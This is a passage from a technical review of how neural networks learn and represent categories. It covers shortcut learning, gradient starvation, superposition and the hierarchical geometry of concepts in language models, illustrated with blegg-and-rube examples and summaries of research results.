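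Until the network learns to distinguish category from lamp, its hidden layer has only one useful direction. Along this direction, a blegg under the white lamp is at 2, a rube under the blue lamp is at −2, and the two rare combinations are at 0. The parallelism score for category is 1, because replacing a rube with a blegg adds 2 under either lamp. But the lamp's score is also 1, along the same direction. A category readout trained under the white lamp would put its threshold at 1 and mistake every blegg under the blue lamp for a rube.

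The transformer that separated correlated factors shows that networks can overcome such correlations. The linear network would also eventually learn to tell the category from the lamp, but it would take much longer because only 5% of the training objects distinguish the two. On the other 95%, a network that treats the lamp as the category makes no errors.

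## Which of the available cues a network comes to rely on

A lamp that matches the category on 95% of objects is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in training but doesn't define the category. Networks often rely on a shortcut even when the same input contains better evidence. This happens partly because all the weights are trained on the same error, so when one cue reduces that error quickly, little remains to train the weights that use other cues.

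### How an easy cue uses up the error

A logistic unit can learn to tell bleggs from rubes by colour and texture, when either cue alone is enough to classify every object. Colour is +3 for bleggs and −3 for rubes, and texture is +1 for bleggs and −1 for rubes. The unit's weights start at 0, so its output and error are both 0.5 for every object.

Each update adds the product of the learning rate (0.2), the error and the cue's value to that cue's weight. The first update raises colour's weight to 0.3 and texture's to 0.1. A blegg's total is then 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, which reduces the error to 0.27, so the second update adds only 0.16 to colour's weight and 0.05 to texture's. The table compares this unit with one that receives only texture.

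| Updates | Error, both cues | Texture's weight, both cues | Error, texture only | Texture's weight, texture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 2.91 |

After 100 updates, the weight on texture in a unit trained with colour is less than a fifth of the weight in a unit trained without it. If colour is missing from a furry object, the first unit gives a probability of 0.63 that the object is a blegg, and the second gives 0.95.

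*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In its analysis, every member of a class has one cue and only some members have another. Neither cue occurs outside the class, so either is enough to identify a member, but the trained network still isn't confident about an object that has only the rarer cue. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a network with 500 hidden units classifies points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network's boundary between the classes depended on both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made the classes separable by the horizontal coordinate alone, and the network then did not use the vertical one.

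Adding a hidden layer widens the gap between colour and texture. Each cue's path then grows exponentially at first, like the modes in Saxe and colleagues' network, and here the growth rate is proportional to the size of the cue. Because colour is three times as large a cue as texture, its path has grown a thousandfold by the time texture's has grown tenfold. In the single unit, the two weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1 throughout.

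The example also depends on colour never being wrong. If colour is sometimes wrong, the error can't fall to 0, and a single unit eventually reaches the optimal weights whatever the size of the cues.

### Predictivity and availability

A cue's *predictivity* is how often it agrees with the correct answer in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the example, colour and texture are equally predictive, but colour is more available.

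In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested whether a network relies more on an easier cue or a more predictive one. Each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the list carried an easy cue, which one layer of weights can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue based on *XOR*, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy cue agreed with the label, then tested the network on inputs in which one of the cues carried no information. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time. If the cues make independent errors, the best policy is to follow the hard cue whenever they disagree, and following the easy one instead lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

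They found a similar preference in images where two properties each identified the class perfectly. When the properties were shape and colour, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained network but did much worse on shape, and in some layers it did worse on shape than before training. When the properties were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. Probes of an untrained network gave the same order, with colour easiest to decode and texture hardest. Probing a network before training can therefore give an early indication of which cues will dominate.

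Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability separately. They embedded two normally distributed cues in a list of 100 numbers. The core cue had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut was no more predictive than that, and the two cues had a within-category correlation of 0.6. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. They measured *shortcut bias*, the network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of an optimal classifier.

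When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, it is optimal to rely on the core cue about 2.5 times as heavily as on the shortcut. Networks relied on the shortcut more than is optimal when its signal was 64 times as large as the core cue's, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Networks with linear hidden units showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. The linear result makes sense because multiplying a cue's signal by 64 only divides its optimal weight by 64.

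Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how predictivity and amplification trade off in very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the amplification of a cue and μ its average for one category, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the categories. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ, while a linear network has no such preference. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 0.84, so the ReLU network would be more sensitive to the less predictive cue if that cue's amplification were more than 1.5 times the other's. I don't expect this threshold to hold exactly in practice, because the derivation assumes very little noise and approximates the ReLU network.

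The effect also occurs with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They reduced the background's availability by enlarging the bird, or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change made the network more accurate on these birds. This is good evidence that availability affects how much a network relies on a cue, because these changes don't affect how often the background matches the bird.

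An easy property can dominate a network's activations even when the network computes a hard one equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to compute two properties, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The variance it explained kept growing even while the network was learning the hard property.

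Training on the hard property first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from how it was measured, because a network can compute "odd" through several intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the hard property, the gap disappeared in networks trained on that property first. The variance a property explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

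### Shortcuts as strong modes

Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which networks learn strong modes first, suggests why they learn shortcuts early. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make a related argument using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much training on one example changes the network's output for another. The kernel's *eigenfunctions* are output patterns that a very wide network learns independently of one another, each at a speed proportional to its *eigenvalue*. Lim and colleagues show that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues in linear networks trained on clustered data.

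Suppose 45% of objects are bleggs under the white lamp, 45% are rubes under the blue lamp, and the two rare combinations make up 5% each. In the simplest case, the centres of the four clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. With a variance of 0.1 within each cluster, the eigenvalues are 0.55 for the common clusters and 0.15 for the rare ones, so the network learns the common clusters 3.7 times as fast. After training, the directions of the common clusters still have larger weights, 0.82 compared with 0.33. If the variance is 0.001, the final weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98.

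These final weights are the best linear fit to the training data, so more training wouldn't correct the imbalance. This is compatible with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because Hermann and colleagues measured reliance beyond what the training data justify, and here the training data justify giving the common clusters more weight. In a small ReLU image network, Lim and colleagues found that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues focused on the background in bird photographs. When the task was to recognize blonde hair, those patterns focused on the edges of the face or the background.

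### A shortcut that suppresses the category

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can keep a network from learning the category. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The category depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the category in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent trains both layers on fresh batches of examples.

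The theorem covers roughly the training time the network would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut. By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The result holds as d grows large, provided λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. The starting weights and learning rate must be small, within bounds that depend on d. The number of hidden units must lie between a power of log d and a power of d, and each batch must contain far more than d examples.

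The shortcut starts with an advantage because it correlates with the answer on its own. From the first updates, it pushes the hidden weights in a consistent direction, while the corresponding push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both then grow exponentially. Once the shortcut is large, the network is confident and right about almost every example, so little error remains. If γ is the log-odds that the network bases on the shortcut, the shortcut's weights grow in proportion to

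1 − λ − σ(γ)

where σ is the logistic function. A factor of e^−γ meanwhile holds back the XOR weights, so they end up not much larger than they started.

Exceptions to the shortcut can weaken this suppression. The expression above reaches 0 at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the log-odds that the shortcut is correct. With 10% exceptions this is 2.20, and the network still makes errors from which it could learn XOR. With very rare exceptions, γ can grow much larger before reaching this point. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR at around step 500.

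LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with a single hidden unit, in which XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut. If XOR starts at a strength of 0.01, their formula says this takes 13, 59 and 404 units of time for exception rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. In this model, rare exceptions delay learning of the category but don't prevent it. The full network can be slower. In one simulation with 10% exceptions, it still strongly suppressed XOR late in training.

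### More data and harder cues

With enough data, a network may still come to rely on the more predictive cue. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used cues based on *parity*, which is whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make a cue less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Paren trained transformers and *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. In one experiment, an eight-bit cue was right 85% of the time, while a second cue varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive cue in every case. Hermann and Lampinen trained their network on 256 examples, so its preference for the easier cue may partly reflect too little data.

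In a harder test, Paren combined five easy cues that were each right 60% of the time with one hard cue that was always right. A majority vote of the easy cues would be right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% accuracy in training but struggled to use the hard cue once it had ten bits or more. They could use a longer hard cue when the easy cues had only two bits each. The easy cues alone couldn't have produced 99.9% accuracy, so the networks must have memorized many examples.

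When every batch contained new examples, the perceptrons improved but the transformers often did worse. With a single cue, the transformers had handled noise better, and the perceptrons had handled long strings better. These differences are hard to attribute to architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

### Whether early training fixes the choice

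If a network first learns from data in which the shortcut is unreliable, it might continue to rely on the category after the shortcut becomes reliable. Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) by laying textures over photographs from ten classes. They varied how often the texture matched the class in early training, then trained the networks on data in which texture was a strong shortcut. They tested the networks on images with textures from the wrong class.

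| Early texture match | Accuracy before shortcut training | After one pass through the data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Early training with unreliable textures helped at first, but one pass through the new data removed most of the benefit. Degrading the images didn't help if the texture still always matched the class. Small networks trained on handwritten digits kept more of the benefit. After one pass, a convolutional network that had started with a 25% match still classified 63% of conflicting digits correctly, compared with 12.5% for one that had started with a 75% match. Early training with unreliable cues may therefore slow shortcut learning, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

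### Whether retraining the last layer can recover the category

A network that relies on a shortcut may still encode the category. Suppose one hidden feature is −1 under the blue lamp and +1 otherwise, another is +1 for bleggs and −1 for rubes, and their output weights are 3 and 1. A blegg under the blue lamp gets −3 + 1 = −2, so the network classifies it as a rube. Retraining only the last layer on objects lit by a randomly chosen lamp would bring the lamp feature's weight close to 0 and correct the mistake. If the network has no category feature, no choice of output weights will help.

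Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, relies on this possibility. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it assumes the network has learned both the shortcut and the category. Hermann and Lampinen's results partly support this assumption. Their image networks still encoded, to some extent, shapes and textures they did not rely on, but probes could reliably read the hard XOR cue only from networks that used it. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

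The 2026 proof helps explain when the assumption fails. When exceptions to the shortcut become rare fast enough, the XOR weights in the hidden layer barely grow, so a new last layer has almost no learned XOR features to use. The theorem doesn't rule out that a very wide hidden layer could still carry some information about XOR through its random starting weights.

The evidence that retraining the last layer can work comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations in which λ stayed large. Some hidden units specialized in the shortcut and others in XOR, so retraining could give the XOR units more weight. But with the largest λ, the network eventually classified the exceptions correctly without retraining. Retraining should therefore be most useful when the network has learned the category but its output still follows the shortcut.

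The data used to retrain the last layer also matter. Park and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features, mostly from pretrained image networks. Accuracy on images with conflicting textures was 56.9% when textures in the classifier's training data matched the class at the chance rate, and 11.4% when they always matched. This shows that a new last layer can make little use of good evidence about the object if its own training data contain the shortcut. It doesn't test recovery from a shortcut, because the underlying networks had not been trained on these textures.

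### When a network has to combine cues

In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) trained networks on images from three classes. Each image contained an easy cue, a pattern of pixels, and a harder one, a combination of three symbols. When both cues were always right, a network with 100 hidden units classified 96% of images correctly from the pattern alone but only 33% from the symbols alone, which is chance level. When the pattern was wrong in 23% of training images and the symbols were still always right, accuracy from the symbols alone rose to 85%, although the network could have relied on them entirely.

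A network has a stronger reason to combine cues if no cue is sufficient alone and they fail on different examples. Suppose a logistic unit has three cues that are each right 80% of the time. It has already learned the first and gives it the correct log-odds of 1.39, so its error is 0.2 when that cue is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The average push on the second cue's weight then depends on where the cues fail:

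| Where the cues fail | Accuracy of the first cue | Accuracy of a majority vote | Push on the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same examples | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Independently | 80% | 90% | 0.19 |
| Never on the same example | 80% | 100% | 0.24 |

Before the unit learned anything, the push was 0.30 in all three cases. If the cues fail together, the second cue helps on examples where the first is right and hurts equally where the first is wrong, so the second cue's weight doesn't change. If they fail on different examples, the second cue tends to be right where the errors are largest.

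Even when training strongly favors a second cue, a network may not learn to rely on it if the cue is hard to extract or if the network can memorize the exceptions to the shortcut. Discarding some of the objects that the shortcut classifies correctly makes the ones it misclassifies a larger share of the training data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, this slows the early growth of the shortcut. But discarding objects adds no new exceptions, so a network that sees only a few bleggs under the blue lamp could still memorize each one.

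## How categories and their correlated features are arranged inside a network

A language model may need to represent many more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream but more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if each token needs its own direction, many of them have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called *superposition*. Which directions overlap depends partly on which properties occur together in the training data. Researchers disagree about what can be inferred about the model from the resulting arrangement.

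### Overlap as noise

A network can store three properties in two dimensions by representing them as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. It reads each property by projecting its stored vector onto that property's direction. If only the first property is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The effect of one property on another's readout is called *interference*. Here a ReLU removes it by setting both negative readouts to 0. If the first two properties are both present, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers those two at only half strength. This loss rarely matters when properties are rare and unrelated. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one.

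This is the standard picture of superposition, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In this picture, interference is noise, so a network should spread its directions as far apart as it can, often in regular shapes, and use ReLUs and negative biases to filter out the noise that remains. In language models, though, features for related things cluster together, and the features for the twelve months lie in a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues think the standard picture leaves out these patterns because it comes from experiments with rare, mostly uncorrelated properties.

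### Overlap as evidence

Prieto and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. The input is a list of words, each coded 1 if it occurs in a passage and 0 if it doesn't. Each word i has a direction wᵢ in the hidden layer, which the network uses both to store the word and to read it back. Its reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

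where fᵢ is the word's input value, bᵢ is a bias, and the sum runs over all the other words j. The first term is the signal from the word itself and the sum is the interference.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" have to share one dimension, and both have direction 1 and bias −1. If both words occur, each reconstruction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one occurs, both reconstructions are 0, which is wrong for the word that occurred but right for the other. If the words were independent and each occurred in 5% of passages, 95% of each word's occurrences would be without the other, and the arrangement would be nearly useless. If they almost always occur together, the arrangement produces few errors and saves a dimension. The directions overlap equally in both cases, but interference from one word is good evidence that the other is present only when the words usually occur together. Prieto and colleagues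 call this *constructive interference*.

The autoencoder that learned to reproduce five blegg cues through one hidden unit works in the same way, reconstructing each cue as the average of all five. For a typical blegg, a fifth of the reconstructed colour comes from colour itself and the rest from interference by the other four cues. If a blegg has the colour of a rube, coded −1, and the other four cues are +1, the reconstructed colour is 0.6, which is still on the blegg side. The interference that the standard picture treats as noise is here the pooled evidence about the category. The products wᵢ · wⱼ act like the direct connections between cues in Yudkowsky's first network, although they all run through a single central unit, as in his second. But a single unit retains only 49% of the variance in the five cues.

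Constructive interference also allows smaller weights. To reconstruct a word without help from others, a network needs a direction with a squared length of about 1, so 10,000 words need a total squared length of about 10,000. If the words vary together in only 1,000 independent patterns, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct them all with a total of 1,000. Each word then supplies a tenth of its own reconstruction on average. *Weight decay*, a common training method that keeps weights small, therefore favours constructive interference. A small hidden layer also favours it, because there is no room to store each word separately.

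Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial properties arranged in a circle so that neighbours tended to occur together. When the hidden layer had fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder reproduced the circle, as a linear autoencoder does. With six to ten dimensions, it paired the properties in opposite directions and relied on the ReLU to filter the interference. With twelve dimensions, it gave each property its own perpendicular direction and the circle disappeared.

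### Ten thousand words of WikiText

Prieto and colleagues ran their main experiment on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words, and recorded which ones occurred in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave them about 1.6 million training examples with realistic correlations, and they know exactly what the network has to store.

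With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions formed clear clusters, including ones for verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them, and both results fit the theory.

The months formed a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The same circle appears in the raw data, without any network. "Christmas" and "summer" lie near the months they tend to occur with, so "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, because directions spread evenly around a circle add up to zero. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the network did not need a ReLU to filter their interference.

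The network used both interference and filtering to reconstruct many words. When "Christmas" was the only input word, the network reconstructed it with a value of only 0.2. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words brought this value closer to 1. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but in context its reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word occurred. When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from wrongly reconstructing it.

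A network can place a word in a sensible cluster even when it represents that word poorly. Words whose reconstruction explained less than 30% of their variance still formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned what kind of word each one was from the words it appeared with, but didn't have enough room to record reliably whether that particular word was present. So a researcher who finds a property's direction in a sensible cluster can't conclude that the network distinguishes that property from others in the cluster.

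An autoencoder that ignores word order is also much simpler than a language model. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circle in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had occurred so far, which is still close to the autoencoder's task. They also say they can't yet predict in general whether a network will use interference or filter it out.

### Why separate training runs agree

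If correlations in the data shape the arrangement, networks trained separately on the same data should end up with similar arrangements. Their weights may still differ, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the angles between them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore measured the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions within each network and compared these cosines between networks.

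They trained small networks to add up the evidence for each of several classes and name the class with the most. In the case they illustrate, seven classes had to pass through two hidden dimensions. With uncorrelated inputs, networks with different starting weights arrived at very different arrangements. The arrangements were more alike when the classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, and nearly identical when neighbouring classes around a circle did. The researchers compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition, and all the differences between conditions were statistically significant. Small input changes designed to fool one network also fooled another 5% of the time with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with paired classes and 98% with classes around a circle, which is indirect evidence that the arrangements were increasingly similar.

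Stevinson and colleagues compared image classifiers, training five for each setting from different starting weights. For each network, they made a table of the cosines between class directions. They then scored the similarity between networks by correlating their tables, so identical tables would score 1.

| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
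| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These scores are high, but as the number of dimensions grew, they fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on Tiny ImageNet, so they don't show that tighter compression makes the arrangements more alike. The researchers also didn't vary the correlations in these images. Each image has a single label, so "cat" and "dog" never occur together as labels, but their directions are close because cats and dogs look alike. The agreement between runs is good evidence that the data shape the arrangement, but only the artificial task shows the effect of changing the correlations.

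The two papers share several authors but explain the role of correlation differently. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks arrange properties that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible, and in their paired condition the two members of a pair became perpendicular. In the autoencoder, words that often occur together moved closer. This difference may come from the tasks. The autoencoder has to output both "December" and "Christmas", so evidence for one can count toward the other. The classifier has to identify which of two active classes has more evidence, and sharing evidence between them would hide the difference. If so, the arrangement depends on what the network has to output as well as on correlations in the input.

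### A narrower category as a refinement of a broader one

Some categories are correlated because one includes the other, as "animal" includes "bird". Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025) give an influential account of how language models represent this relationship. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes that account and offers a rival explanation.

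Park, Choe and colleagues start from the premise that moving a model's activations along the direction for a concept should make the model more likely to express that concept, without changing anything unrelated. Changing "bird" to "fish" should therefore not change the probability of "animal". For example, the direction for "animal" could be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "fish" (2, −1). Going from "bird" to "fish" then changes only the second number, and a readout along the "animal" direction gives the same value for both. Each narrower concept consists of the broader one plus a *refinement* at right angles to it, here (0, 1) or (0, −1). The square representation also kept category and lamp at right angles, but here one category includes the other.

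The test for this is to subtract the broader concept's vector from a narrower concept's vector, then measure the cosine between the result and the broader concept's vector. The cosine should be 0. In language models it is usually close to 0 for the *unembedding*, the set of vectors, one per token, that a model multiplies by its final activations to score each possible next token.

### A hierarchy from word counts

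Nava and Wyart argue that the same arrangement follows from which words occur near each other. They compare how often two words do so, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would if they were unrelated, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Each entry in the table is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as expected by chance. Earlier work showed that the table's strongest modes approximate the word vectors learned by word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words around it.

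The first assumption is that M depends only on how many steps apart two words are in WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. "Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and three from "plant". The second assumption is that M is positive and gets smaller with every step. The theorems also require a regular tree. In the main case, every word above the bottom level has exactly two words directly below it. The main theory ignores the noise in real word counts.

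The first theorem is that the modes match the structure of the tree. Each mode can be chosen either to give all words at the same level the same number or to contrast the two branches below one word and be 0 everywhere else. This follows from symmetry, since a word outside the "animal" branch is equally far from "bird" and "fish" and so can't contribute to the contrast between them.

The second theorem concerns the order of the modes by strength. The strongest mode has the same sign for every word and separates words only by level. Among the contrasts between branches, the strongest at a higher split is always at least as strong as the strongest at a lower split. Word vectors with few dimensions therefore keep broad distinctions and lose fine ones.

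In a tree of seven words, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Nava and Wyart found that M fell roughly exponentially with distance in Wikipedia text. They fitted the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words. This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, then 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for one to four steps.

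Now give the animal branch +1 and the plant branch −1. "Bird" gets 1.97 from itself, 0.57 from "animal" and 0.17 from "fish", and loses 0.05 to "plant" and 0.01 each to "flower" and "tree", for a total of 2.63. In the contrast between "bird" and "fish", it gets 1.97 from itself and loses 0.17 to "fish", for a total of 1.80. The broader contrast is stronger because words in the same branch support one another. With the best numbers for each word, the strengths are:

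| Mode | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same sign for all words, varying by level | 3.47 |
| Plant branch against animal branch | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Three modes that contrast levels | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

Saxe and colleagues obtained a similar order from the properties of animals and plants. Here, the tendency of related words to occur together is enough, without properties or category names.

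### How well the word-count theory fits

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 11,735 words, each with one clear meaning in WordNet and a single token in Gemma 2B, an open language model. They sampled trees of 15 words and compared the leading modes of the words' vectors with those the theory predicted. On average across many trees, both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding matched the predictions much better than they did with shuffled words. Gemma's unembedding also matched better than it did in a stricter control that kept the same 15 words and shuffled only their places in the tree.

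Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec-style vectors directly from the word-count table, so that test mainly shows that real word counts follow the tree. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text, so its match is stronger evidence about language models. But the theory doesn't explain how a transformer would learn these vectors. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker, though still better than chance.

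They also applied Park, Choe and colleagues' test to artificial word vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines again clustered near 0, with more spread than in Gemma. Even without noise, the cosines weren't exactly 0, so the theory predicts approximate right angles, while the functional account predicts exact ones.

Averaging can explain much of this result. The test estimates a concept's vector from the words that fall under it, in the simplest case by averaging their vectors. If half of the words under "animal" are birds and half are fish, with averages of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average for "animal" is (2, 0). The difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors is then (0, 1), which is at right angles to the "animal" vector. This happens whenever two equally large groups have average vectors of the same length, even if the animals were divided at random. The actual estimate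 also accounts for how much the words vary, so averaging isn't the full explanation. But a cosine near 0 is still weak evidence that a model has a special way of representing hierarchies.

### Hierarchies across layers

The unembedding has one fixed vector per token, so it can't show how a model represents a name that spans several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", or what happens in the model's earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied both in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The hierarchies covered locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms, and the study kept only facts that the model already recalled correctly.

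For each kind of hierarchy and each level, the researchers estimated a linear map from a model's activations for an item, such as "Osaka", to its later activations for the broader category, "Japan". Running the map backwards gave a direction for "part of Japan". They tested the map on branches they had not used to estimate it. For example, they estimated the map for locations using Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa.

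They measured two things. *Accuracy* is how often the direction that best matches an item's activations belongs to the correct category. *Causality* is how often changing the activations changes the model's preference. Given "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then considered "Germany" more likely than "France". The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

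| | Locations | Topics | People | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Causality | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Directions made by averaging the items in each category did worse on both measures. Their causality score for people was 0.10. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy on organisms was 0.80 but causality was 0.12, on examples that all four models had answered correctly. Directions that make a category easy to read from a model's activations can therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

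The same gap appeared between domains. A map estimated on one domain often identified categories in another, but using it to change activations there had much less effect, and almost none for some pairs of domains. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand.

They also report that these subspaces have similar shapes. The measured difference in shape between two sets of points averaged 1.88 for pairs of domains and 4.87 for a domain paired with a set of ordinary nouns. Some of the gap between these averages may come from processing, because the points for the domains had been through the estimated maps and the averaging, while those for the nouns came straight from the model.

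The results don't show that models store one consistent tree. Sakata and colleagues read each level separately, and the results sometimes conflict. For the Chinese city of Leping, they got India at one level and Eastern Asia at the next. Park, Choe and colleagues' account predicts that turning France into Germany leaves "Europe" unchanged, but the causality score doesn't test this because it compares only the old and new categories.

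### Whether the arrangement shows that a model uses the category

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that word counts are enough to produce a very similar arrangement. Finding the arrangement in a model therefore doesn't show whether anything besides word counts helped produce it, since a model that benefited from keeping "animal" fixed while changing "bird" to "fish" might learn the same vectors.

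Even if the hierarchy in the word vectors came entirely from word counts, it could still affect a model's output. If a model used the vectors for the seven words above as its unembedding, adding the vector for "bird" to its final activations would raise the score of "bird" by 1.97, "animal" by 0.57, "fish" by 0.17 and "flower" by 0.01. No step in this process would compute whether something is an animal.

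Some arrangements can't be explained by which inputs occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another, using 1,000 cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities for the network to copy. It still arranged them as a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. The map's shape alone couldn't show that the network used it, so the researchers tested this by removing parts of the network's internal representation. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when they kept just the directions that encoded the map, but fell to 22% when they removed those directions, which showed that the network relied on the map.

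The vectors for a blegg's features, "blue", "furred" and "egg-shaped", could cluster just because the words often occur in the same texts. A model with such a cluster might still classify a furred purple egg by its colour alone.

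## How context changes what a category representation concludes

The correct category for a furred purple egg may differ from one factory to another. *Context* here means everything in the input other than the cue being considered. It can change the prior, change how strongly the cue counts as evidence, or bring in stored knowledge that isn't in the input. Each of these effects requires a different operation.

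### A bias, a gate and a lookup

Suppose a sorter reads in a delivery note that 90% of the objects in a crate are bleggs. The prior odds are 9 to 1, so the sorter should add ln 9 = 2.20 to the log-odds of "blegg", whatever the object's cues. This works like a bias that depends on the text. In a transformer, attention can carry the information from the note to the current position and add it to the residual stream along the category's direction.

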